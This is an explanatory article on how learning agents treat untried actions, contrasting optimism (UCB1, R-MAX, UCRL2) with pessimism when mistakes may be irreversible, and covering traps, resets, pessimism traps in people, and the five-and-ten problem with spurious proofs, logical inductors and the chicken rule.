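# Optimism and Pessimism About Untried Actions When Mistakes Can Be Irreversible

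## Untried actions and mistakes that cannot be undone

In the theory of learning and decision-making, optimism and pessimism are two ways of judging an action that an agent has never taken. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives something in return, such as a person picking a restaurant, a robot arm moving cups, or a program trading shares. An agent that learns only from experience has no data on untried actions, so it has to assume something about them before it can choose. An optimistic agent assumes that an untried action is as good as the evidence allows and tends to try it, while a pessimistic agent assumes that the action is as bad as the evidence allows and tends to avoid it. The better assumption depends heavily on whether the agent can undo a bad choice.

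Most of the formal work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from rewards, which are numbers that score each step. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state, the agent takes an action, which yields a reward and leads to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, though many authors discount later rewards so that they count for less. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities and learns them partly by exploration, which means taking an action to gain information rather than for its expected reward.

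Researchers score a learner by comparing it with an agent that already knew how best to act. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines regret as the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best informed policy. Researchers usually aim for "sublinear" regret, meaning that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

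Optimism and pessimism both have precise forms in this setting. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe the optimistic recipe, known as "optimism in the face of uncertainty": collect every MDP that the data leave plausible, then follow the policy that does best in the most favourable of them. Pessimism, also called conservatism, looks at the least favourable one instead and picks the policy whose worst plausible result is best, a rule known as maximin. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) puts it in one sentence: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." The two rules also serve different ends. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), optimism exists to encourage exploration and pessimism to discourage novelty. An agent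 can also do neither and go by Bayesian expected value, the average over all hypotheses, with each hypothesis counting in proportion to its probability. (For a single action, the ends of the plausible range of values are its confidence bounds, and they close in as data accumulate.)

### A known action and an untried one

Suppose an agent has 100 steps. It knows that one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action, which it has never tried, gives 1 per step in a good world and 0 in a bad one. The agent cannot tell in advance which world it is in.

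If the agent can switch back at will, one try is enough to show which world it is in. In the bad world, the try earns nothing instead of the known action's 0.5, and the agent returns to the known action for the other 99 steps, ending with 49.5 instead of 50. In the good world, it stays with the new action and ends with 100. An agent that never tries the new action ends with 50 in either world and never learns whether it could have earned 100.

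If the first try is final, the agent must keep its result for all the remaining steps. The optimist then ends with either 100 or 0, and the pessimist ends with 50.

| Regret over 100 steps | Good world | Bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, agent tries once | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversible, agent never tries | 50 | 0 |
| Final, agent tries | 0 | 50 |
| Final, agent never tries | 50 | 0 |

In the reversible version, optimism looks plainly better, but a strict pessimist still declines the test. The known action guarantees 50 and the test guarantees only 49.5, so a pessimist following maximin gives up a possible gain of 50 to avoid a possible loss of half a point. In the final version, the two attitudes have the same worst-case regret, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

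A Bayesian agent can break the tie by assigning a probability *p* to the good world. In the final version, trying is worth 100*p* on average and the known action is worth 50, so trying has the higher expected value only when *p* is above one half. Waiting does not help, because the known action reveals nothing about the other one. An agent that tries after *k* steps expects a total of 100*p* + *k*(0.5 − *p*), which is highest at *k* = 0 if *p* is above one half and at *k* = 100 if *p* is below it. In the reversible version, a single try is worth 100*p* + 49.5(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 50 when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. The probability needed to justify trying is therefore about fifty times as high when the agent cannot go back.

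### Ignorance is different from chance

In this example, the world is already either good or bad, and the agent could find out which by trying the action once. A different action might pay 1 or 0 at every step depending on a fresh toss of a coin the agent knows is fair. If the agent gives the good and bad worlds even odds, it expects 0.5 from the first step of either action. But the agent learns nothing from trying the coin action, because it already knows that a hundred steps will pay 50 on average, typically give or take 5. With the untried action, and the freedom to switch back, the plan "try once and then keep whichever is better" is worth 74.75 over a hundred steps at the same even odds, and the extra 24.75 comes entirely from the possibility of learning.

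Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a worst-case rule can make sense even when chance is the only source of uncertainty. An agent that knows the exact odds may still be averse to risk and want the largest reward it can secure with, say, 95% probability. Simeone proves that it can get this by playing maximin over a suitably chosen set of outcomes with a total probability of 95%. Pessimism about untried actions instead takes the worst case over the worlds that the agent cannot yet rule out, and more data can shrink that set.

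### Costly mistakes and traps

Many real mistakes lose the agent more than half a point but less than all its future reward. Suppose that in the bad world the untried action locks the agent into zero reward for *L* steps, after which it can return to the known action. The agent then loses 0.5*L* points, and the Bayesian threshold for trying the action is *L*/(100 + *L*). If it loses one step, the threshold is 1%, as before. If it loses thirty steps, it loses 15 points and the threshold rises to 23%. If it loses a hundred steps, the problem is the same as the final version, and the threshold is one half.

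If the agent has 10,000 steps instead of 100, thirty lost steps still lose it 15 points, and the threshold for trying drops to about 0.3%. In the final version, the mistake now loses 5,000 points and the threshold is unchanged. A long future makes the loss from a repairable mistake small relative to what the agent can learn from it, but this does not hold for a trap, a state from which the agent can never regain the lost value. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret must rise at least in proportion to the number of steps. For a repairable mistake, the share of total value lost goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead.

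An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation afterwards, but it does harm only when it leads into a trap. In the good world, the final try is also irreversible, and it does not harm the agent.

Outside toy models, it can be hard to say what counts as undoing an action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied this question for AI agents that edit files, send messages and change databases. In their account, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Deleting a public message fails the last condition, since people may remember it. Restoring a file from a saved copy can meet all three conditions and still do damage if it erases a colleague's later edits. Their draft registry covers 536 software tools and puts 115 in the most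 severe class. The classifier also puts any tool call it does not recognise in that class, a default that is pessimistic about unknown actions. The labels are judgment calls. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe.

A simulation can separate the effect of a trap from that of a merely difficult obstacle. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) does this with matched pairs of hazards. In one task, a simulated point robot has to cross a corridor containing a region that pulls it inwards. In the first version, the pull is stronger than the robot's greatest thrust. The second version has the same rewards and a region of the same size and position, but the pull is only 0.8 of that thrust, so the robot can steer out. Shaik and Venkataraman tested several learning algorithms that get no outside resets. With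 the hazard at full size, the robot ended up stuck for good in nearly every test run of the first version and in none of the second. Even a small risk accumulates over many steps, so an agent with a 1% risk of capture on every step has a 37% chance of being free after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. One method, which learned a model of its surroundings and planned with it, eventually found a fast route across the region that avoided capture, but its exploration had already got robots stuck by then.

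### The symmetric trap

In the final version of the 100-step example, the pessimist could keep taking a known action. If that action is removed, the agent must choose between two untried actions, left and right. One leads to a reward of 1 on every step forever and the other to a reward of 0, whatever the agent does later. Left is the good action in world A and right is the good action in world B, and the agent has no information about which world it is in.

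No algorithm does well in both worlds. Let *q* be the probability that the algorithm starts with the left action. This *q* is the same in both worlds, because the agent has observed nothing that differs between them when it chooses. Over *T* steps, the algorithm's expected reward is *qT* in world A and (1 − *q*)*T* in world B. These add up to *T*, so the smaller is at most *T*/2. An informed agent would collect *T* in either world, so every algorithm loses at least half of the attainable reward, in expectation, in one of them. An algorithm that always starts with the same action loses everything in one world, and one that tosses a fair coin loses half in each, on average. Discounting replaces *T* with another constant but does not change the argument. More computing power would not help, because the information arrives only after the choice.

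Kosoy uses a close variant in which the agent earns 1 as long as it repeats the good action, and a single wrong move drops it into the trap. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two mirrored environments. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the problem "Heaven or Hell". Osband and Van Roy state the *T*/2 bound for the case where both worlds are equally likely. The example goes back at least to Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

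Neither optimism nor pessimism helps the agent choose here. Under optimism both actions could be worth 1 per step, and under pessimism both could be worth 0, so they tie either way. Bayesian expected value at even odds also ties them, at 0.5 each, but it has one advantage. *computational complexity of rl with traps*, a short forum post, points out that choosing the best action on average remains a well-defined goal when traps exist, whereas vanishing regret can be impossible to guarantee. Even without that guarantee, the agent can still choose as well as its beliefs permit.

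A similar limit holds when the agent knows what its actions lead to but not which results are desirable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures regret as the proportion of attainable value lost, and finds that if the agent cannot learn the true reward function, every policy loses at least half of that value in the worst case. Having a human supply the true rewards later often reduces the worst-case loss only slightly, particularly if the agent had to make an irreversible decision early on.

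### Ways out

No algorithm escapes the symmetric trap unaided, so any useful guarantee needs an added assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups: the agent can recover from every error, it has prior knowledge about what is dangerous, or it can get outside help.

The most common assumption is recoverability. It can take the form of a "communicating" MDP, which has no traps because some policy leads from any state to any other, or of a periodic reset to the starting state. When such an assumption holds, an algorithm can try everything without getting permanently stuck. The same algorithm is dangerous when the assumption fails because, as Kosoy observes, learners designed for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a good simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft if the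 simulator misses details that matter.

A less obvious way to assume recoverability is to change how mistakes are counted. Hutter suggested comparing the agent with an informed one on the history that the agent itself produced, so that the fatal first choice counts as one wrong decision and not as *T* lost rewards. He thought this fairer because nobody deserves much blame for a single wrong decision made with too little information. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally worthless and the agent can make no further mistakes. Hutter's count seems reasonable as a measure of how well the agent reasons, but it doesn't measure whether the agent ended up somewhere tolerable.

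An agent with prior knowledge might start with a list of forbidden actions or a policy that its designers know to be safe. Weaker clues also help. An agent that is rightly 90% confident about which action leads to the good state can expect 90% of the attainable reward. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can perform, someone already has the necessary knowledge. Getting that knowledge into the agent is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally.

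A mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent, avoids part of that difficulty because it does not have to write down everything it knows. In the symmetric trap, the agent needs only one answer from a mentor who knows the correct action to collect the full reward from then on. In larger environments, the agent also has to judge when to ask, which algorithms with mentors are meant to solve.

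## Slot machines: why optimism works when mistakes can be repaired

Optimism has its strongest results in a setting where no mistake is final. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent faces a row of slot machines, or "arms". Each arm pays random rewards between 0 and 1 around a fixed average that the agent does not know. On every step, the agent pulls one arm and sees its reward, but learns nothing about the others. Pulls do not change the machines, so a bad pull loses at most one point and the agent can always go back to another arm. Unlike in the 100-step example, the agent learns little from a single try, because a good arm can pay badly several times in a row. The agent therefore has to decide how many disappointing pulls to accept before it stops trying an arm.

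Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple optimistic rule for this problem, called UCB1 after the upper confidence bound. The agent pulls every arm once. From then on, it always pulls the arm with the highest index, which is

average reward of the arm so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of pulls and *n* is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is an exploration bonus, an amount that the agent adds to an estimate because it has little data. The bonus shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly when it pulls other arms instead.

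Suppose the agent has pulled arm A ten times and arm B twice, and then a new arm C appears.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Bonus | Average plus bonus | Average minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 1.58 | 1.98 | −1.18 |
| C | 0 | none | infinite | infinite | minus infinity |

The optimist pulls C first, since an untried arm has an infinite index. It ranks B above A, even though B has paid less so far. A pessimist that subtracts the bonus ranks the arms in the opposite order, so it chooses A and puts C last.

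The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For any given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's true average lies above its index is at most 1/*t*⁴, or about 1 in 20,000 at *t* = 12. With so little data, a limit this strict produces indices above 1, which is higher than any arm's true average can be, but the indices can still be used to rank the arms. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the rule with 3/2 instead of 2 under the root, and the agent in the example would make the same choices with that constant.

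### How an optimistic mistake corrects itself

If we leave C aside and B is the worse arm, with a true average of 0.4, the optimistic agent overrates B and therefore pulls it. Each pull adds data on B and shrinks its bonus. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its index falls to about 1.30 after five more pulls, while A's has risen to 1.35, so the agent goes back to A. By acting on its mistake, the agent collected the data it needed to correct it.

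Suppose that B is the better arm, with a true average of 0.8, and that its first two pulls were unlucky. The pessimist underrates B and stops pulling it, so it gets no new data to correct the estimate. In this example the pessimist never returns to B, even if A pays nothing from then on. A's lower bound can't fall below about −0.7, because the data on A keep accumulating, while B's lower bound starts at −1.18 and falls further as *t* grows. If A keeps averaging 0.6 over 10,000 pulls, the two unlucky pulls lead this agent to earn about 2,000 points less than it would have earned from B.

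The asymmetry applies only to arms the agent stops pulling. If the pessimist underrates A but keeps pulling it, the new data will correct that estimate too.

Auer and colleagues turned this argument into a guarantee. When UCB1 pulls a worse arm, either the best arm has paid unusually badly so far, or the worse arm has paid unusually well, or the agent has pulled the worse arm too few times to tell them apart. The first two cases are so rare that they add only a small constant to the expected number of bad pulls. The third case ends once the agent has pulled the worse arm about 8 ln *T* / Δ² times, where *T* is the total number of steps and Δ is the gap between the two true averages. Each bad pull loses Δ on average, so with two arms the expected regret is at most

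8 ln *T* / Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ.

With more arms, the bound is the sum of one such term for each worse arm. For two arms that average 0.9 and 0.6, the bound is about 185 points over 1,000 steps and 308 over 100,000, whereas an agent that always pulled the worse arm would lose 300 and 30,000. A smaller gap makes the bound larger, because the agent needs more pulls to tell the arms apart.

No sensible algorithm can do fundamentally better. Auer and colleagues recall that Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically. An agent that always pulls the first arm has no regret when that arm is the best, but *Multi-armed bandits and beyond*, a set of lecture notes, excludes such strategies from the lower bound because their regret is linear in every other case. A pessimist that has settled on a familiar arm is in much the same position.

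### Optimism is one way to keep exploring

An agent can also keep learning by occasionally pulling a random arm. The usual version, ε-greedy, pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. If ε stays constant, regret grows linearly, because the agent keeps pulling worse arms at the same rate. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, regret can stay logarithmic, but the proof requires the agent to know in advance a lower limit on the gap between the best arm and the next best.

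Auer and colleagues compared such rules on seven sets of two or ten arms, with 100,000 pulls per run and 100 runs for each set. A well-tuned ε-greedy agent did best almost everywhere, but its performance fell quickly when the setting was badly chosen. It also did worse when there were many poor arms of different quality, because it explored them all equally. A variant of UCB1 that adjusts its bonus to each arm's variance did nearly as well in most cases without that tuning. I read this as evidence that continued exploration accounts for most of the good performance, and that optimism helps by directing exploration to the arms the agent has least information about.

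Mild optimism may not be enough. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies agents who act one after another. Each sees what earlier agents received, then pulls once, choosing the arm that looks best to them. Agents may judge an arm by any value within a confidence interval of limited width, so the model covers mild optimists as well as pessimists. With either kind of agent, all but a few can end up choosing the worse arm. UCB1 avoids this because a neglected arm's bonus keeps growing until the agent tries it again.

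Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about the arms, draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, and pulls the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates the probabilities from the result and repeats. The chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the agent's current probability that the arm is best, so an arm it has nearly ruled out still gets an occasional pull. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) lists Thompson sampling among the popular algorithms shown in theory to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that no algorithm does better in the very long run.

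Like UCB1, Thompson sampling relies on mistakes being reversible. If the good world has a probability of 10% in the final version of the 100-step example, the agent should leave the untried action alone, judging by expected value. But a Thompson sampler that draws a new sample at every step has a 10% chance of taking the action each time, and the chance that it never does so in 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000.

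### Why an optimal learner can settle on the wrong arm

An agent can act optimally and still never find the best arm. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and must learn it from sales. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises the question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. Rothschild showed that, with a finite set of prices and discounted profits, the answer is in general no.

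Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machine arms. It knows that the first pays 0.5 on every pull. The second pays either 1 or 0, and the probability that it pays 1 is 0.8 if the arm is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent initially considers good and bad equally likely. It values a reward at each step 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

The agent should begin with the uncertain arm, which pays 0.5 on average and also provides information. If the first two pulls pay nothing, the probability that the arm is good falls from 1/2 to 1/5 and then to 1/17. Even if a third pull would reveal for certain whether the arm is good, it would lose about 0.26 points on average right away and gain only about 0.16 in discounted later rewards, so the agent should switch to the known arm. Pulling the known arm gives no information about the uncertain one, so the agent's beliefs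 never change again and it never goes back.

If the uncertain arm is good, an optimal agent still abandons it permanently with probability 1/16, or about 6%. The agent has correctly calculated that further pulls would lower its expected discounted reward, given how heavily it discounts distant rewards, so its choice is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. UCB1 would eventually return to the arm, but its guarantee concerns total undiscounted reward over a long run. The case for optimism therefore requires a long future that matters to the agent, as well as the ability to go back.

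An agent that looks only one step ahead can get stuck even without discounting. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that the probability of a sale at price *x* is either 1.4 − 0.9*x* or 0.8 − 0.3*x*. At a price of 1, both formulas give one half, so the seller can't learn which is right from a sale or a refusal. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two thirds and maximises the expected profit from the next customer will charge every customer 1. This loses about 6% or 8% of the attainable profit, depending on which formula is true. Harrison and colleagues modified the one-step rule to avoid such uninformative prices, and proved that the total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

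### Pessimism traps in people

People can get stuck in a similar way. *Resisting Pessimism Traps* (Morton, 2022) describes members of marginalised groups who have evidence that people like them rarely succeed at some ambitious goal. Giving up can be reasonable for each of them, but it adds to the evidence that discourages the next person. Morton does not think individual optimism is the general remedy, because someone who pursues a difficult goal against the evidence sacrifices other valuable things.

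*Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2024) models such traps as a line of people choosing between two options. Each person has a private hint about which option is better and sees what earlier people chose. Once the inferior option is two choices ahead, everyone after that rationally ignores their own hint and chooses it too. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the line ends up on the inferior option about 16% of the time. A subsidy can break the pattern only if it is the right size. If it is too small, it changes nothing, and if it is too large, later people assume that earlier ones chose the subsidized option for the money. The model leaves out the investment and risk that ambitious goals usually require. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) also covers these traps and separately models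 grit, partly as a form of optimism.

### R-MAX and the need to come back

A slot machine is the same after every pull, but in a Markov decision process an action can also move the agent to another state. The agent may have to cross several familiar and unrewarding states to reach an untried action, and it may not be able to return.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extended optimism to this setting. Its algorithm, R-MAX, keeps a model of the environment in which every state-action pair the agent hasn't tried often enough gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives that reward forever. The agent plans as if this model were true. Once it has tried a pair often enough, it replaces the imaginary result with the frequencies it has observed and plans again.

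Because the agent plans ahead, it will give up immediate reward to reach a distant untested pair. Suppose it can collect 0.5 per step where it is, the highest possible reward is 1, and the nearest untested pair lies 20 unrewarding steps away. Over a planning horizon of 100 steps, the agent's model values the journey at about 80 points and staying at 50, so the agent goes. Either the plan earns nearly as much as the best policy, or the agent has a good chance of reaching something untested and learning from it. Since there are only finitely many pairs to learn about, Brafman and Tennenholtz were able to prove that R-MAX comes close to optimal average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem. Researchers had used exploration bonuses and optimistic starting values as useful tricks for years, but without such a proof.

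The proof relies on the agent visiting the same state-action pair many times. For 10 states, a horizon of 100 steps and a permitted error of 0.1 per step, the algorithm's formula requires about 64 trillion visits before the agent may treat a pair as known. The number is so large because the proof uses very conservative bounds, but the agent could not make even a second visit if the first did irreversible damage that prevented it from returning.

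Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss this limit, using an example much like the symmetric trap. In their guarantee, they therefore compare the agent with what a policy can achieve from the worst starting state. In the trap, that state gives a reward of 0 forever, so an agent that falls into it still meets the standard. They consider their results interesting mainly when the agent can get from any state to any other.

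### How the diameter measures the way back

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) use an environment's diameter *D* to measure how hard it is to get back from a mistake. For any two states, take the policy that travels from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. *D* is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states. If a wrong action takes the agent to a bad region, it may need up to *D* steps on average to return to a good one.

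Their algorithm, UCRL2, plans for the most favourable MDP that the data leave plausible, and makes a new plan whenever it has doubled its number of trials of some state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after *T* steps is at most

34 · *D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ)),

where *S* is the number of states and *A* is the number of actions in each. Regret grows roughly with the square root of time and is therefore sublinear, but the bound is loose in absolute terms. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 1%, it takes about five billion steps before the bound is lower than the total reward at stake. Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable, however, because Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there are environments in which expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(*D* · *S* · *A* · *T*).

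A single one-way door makes the diameter infinite. If a robot can enter a room but never leave it, the expected travel time from that room to any other is infinite, and the UCRL2 bound no longer limits the agent's loss. This happens even if the room is the best place in the building, so an infinite diameter removes the guarantee but does not mean the agent will do badly.

A door that is very hard to open causes nearly the same problem. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out at each step, the diameter is at least a million. The bound is then finite, but with the other numbers unchanged, it takes more than 10¹⁹ steps to become informative. For an agent that runs for fewer steps, the bound is no more useful than if the room were a trap.

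Later work relaxed the assumption somewhat. According to Jaksch and colleagues, the REGAL algorithm of Bartlett and Tewari replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity and tolerates some states that no policy can reach again, but requires the agent to know in advance an upper limit on that quantity, and thus on how much harm a mistake can do.

### What a reset takes for granted

Many guarantees in reinforcement learning leave out the diameter. They assume that experience comes in episodes of *H* steps, and that the agent restarts each episode from a state drawn from the same distribution. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible rate for this setting. To find a policy within ε of the optimal value, an agent needs on the order of *S* · *A* · *H*³ / ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

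The diameter is missing because the reset limits how long a mistake can last. If the agent enters a state it cannot leave by its own actions, it stays there only until the episode ends. With rewards between 0 and 1, a mistake loses at most *H* points, and the next episode begins as if it had not happened. A bandit is the extreme case, in which every episode lasts one step.

For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and an error of one point, the formula gives 320,000 episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a video game, that means restarting the program 320,000 times. With a physical robot, someone has to retrieve or replace the machine after every fall, and the regret does not include that cost. In medicine, the next episode may be a different patient, so starting again does not help the previous patient.

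Steier observes that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, and that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. Steier recommends a guarantee that the final policy is close to optimal with high probability. This guarantee protects patients treated after the learning phase, but does not by itself limit the harm to patients treated during it.

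## The five-and-ten problem: wrong beliefs about an action never taken

In the slot machine example, two unlucky pulls left a pessimist with a wrong estimate that it never corrected, because it stopped pulling the arm. An agent that reasons about its own behaviour can get stuck in the same way without any bad luck. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Some agents with sensible-looking decision rules take the $5 because they are convinced that taking the $10 would leave them with less. Since they never take the $10, nothing they observe contradicts that belief.

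*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it reasons about. A person playing a video game is outside the game and can compare what different button presses would do. This comparison is harder for a program that knows its own source code, because its choice is a fact about the world that it can try to work out. If the program is deterministic and works out which of the two bills it will take, it has to judge the other bill by asking what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do.

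Ordinary probability theory doesn't define the expected value of an action that an agent is certain not to take. The expected value is an average over the cases in which the agent takes the action, and if those cases have probability zero, the formula divides zero by zero. A little randomness can give the action a positive probability, which makes the formula work, but the result can still be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. When this agent evaluates the best action, it infers that taking it would mean its circuits were damaged, and it may reject the action for that reason.

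### A proof that makes itself true

The simplest version uses an agent that acts on mathematical proofs. The agent knows its own code and knows that it gets the value of whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10, it gets *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

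The trouble comes from formal logic, where an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent does not take the $10, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". The agent can't use either statement to work out what the $10 bill is worth.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent can prove P:

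1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. An agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent gets $5, and the second half holds because the agent does not take the $10.
3. The agent's own logic can reproduce these two steps, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

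Researchers call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and P is a true statement about this agent. Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because finding the proof requires a long search.

Whether an agent is misled by a spurious proof depends on how it searches for proofs. An agent that looks at short proofs first will take the $10 here, because the real payoffs are very easy to prove. But if someone rewrites the rules of the world in an equivalent form that is harder to predict, the spurious proof may be the shorter one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the argument requires the agent to know a good deal about the order in which it would find proofs. (These agents are based on updateless decision theory, or UDT.) An earlier forum post, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), credits Benja Fallenstein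 with noticing the problem and describes an agent that goes wrong because a malicious component gives it a valid but spurious proof.

### A bet that nobody ever settles

Most agents can't prove what their actions lead to and have to learn it. An agent has to take $10 bills to build up a record of what taking them leads to, so learning may not correct a wrong belief about an action it never takes.

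Scott Garrabrant studied this with logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has had time to prove or refute them. A logical inductor works like a market. Its traders are simple programs that buy and sell shares in statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. The share's price is the statement's probability, so a price of 30 cents means 30%. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the prices have a pattern of errors that a program could easily detect, some trader will profit from it, and its trades will push the prices towards the truth.

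An agent can use these prices to make decisions, an approach known as logical inductor decision theory. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills. Its utility is 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. In each round, the agent uses the market to estimate its expected utility if it takes the $5 and its expected utility if it takes the $10. It takes the $5 if the first estimate is higher and the $10 otherwise.

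The market forms these estimates from conditional contracts. Suppose a buyer pays 40 cents for a contract that pays out the agent's utility in dollars if the agent takes the $10. If it does, the buyer receives $1. If it takes the $5, the contract is void and the buyer gets the 40 cents back.

Garrabrant then gives one trader most of the money in the market. This trader bets, correctly, that taking the $5 leads to a utility of 0.5. It also bets that taking the $10 leads to a utility of about 0, and it stakes so much that the price falls almost to zero. The other traders can buy at that price, but together they don't have enough money to push it back up. The agent compares 0.5 with almost 0 and takes the $5. The rich trader's first bet comes out as predicted and its second is void, so it keeps all its money and makes the same bets in the next round. It would lose nearly $1 on every contract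 if the agent took the $10 even once, but its bet keeps the agent from doing so.

Garrabrant proved only that some logical inductors behave this way; a typical one might not. A commenter, William_S, asked how representative the rich trader is. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are too hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often look at bad cases like this one. Eisenstat expects such cases to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called this a difficult question. Eisenstat added that an inductor modified to give probability 1 to anything already proven would solve this particular problem, because the payoffs are so easy to prove. The rich trader is a more serious problem when the agent can only generalise from experience.

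William_S also suggested adding traders that keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not cost the rich trader anything. Its contracts are void unless the agent takes the $10, so the agent has to actually take the $10 now and then for the trader to lose money, whatever the market's probability of that action.

Later work examines other problems that can arise when an agent predicts its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an idealised agent that uses a single model for its actions and its observations. In a trivial world where each round's reward equals the action, 0 or 1, there are some sequences of actions for which the model never becomes reliably certain of this rule. But no computer program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't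 know whether the agent would ever produce one. They also show that a standard correction to the model's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead constructs a new class of models intended to include the agent itself.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix for agents that act on proofs. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take one of them. If it can, it takes that option immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

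If the agent's logic is sound, the rule never applies. A proof that the agent will not take the $10 would make it take the $10, so its conclusion would be false, which sound logic does not allow. The agent therefore can't prove that it will leave the $10, and so can't use that proof to make "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" true by default. It can still prove what each bill pays, so it takes the $10 and has a correct belief about the $5 without ever taking it.

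Benson-Tilsen found that this repair is a form of optimism. His agent can ask an oracle whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If it could prove that it will not take an action, it could prove every payoff for that action and would record whichever came first on the list. The order of the list is an assumption about actions that the agent can prove it won't take. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for his class of agents, the list guarantees the best action whatever the real payoffs are if and only if it starts with the highest possible payoff for every action.

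His result makes it easy to test both attitudes on the two bills. Suppose the optimist starts both lists at $10. Even if it could prove that it will not take the $10 bill, it would still record $10 for it. It would have no reason to prefer the $5 bill unless its record for the $5 bill were false, and an agent with sound logic never acts on a false record. The self-fulfilling argument therefore fails, and the agent takes the $10.

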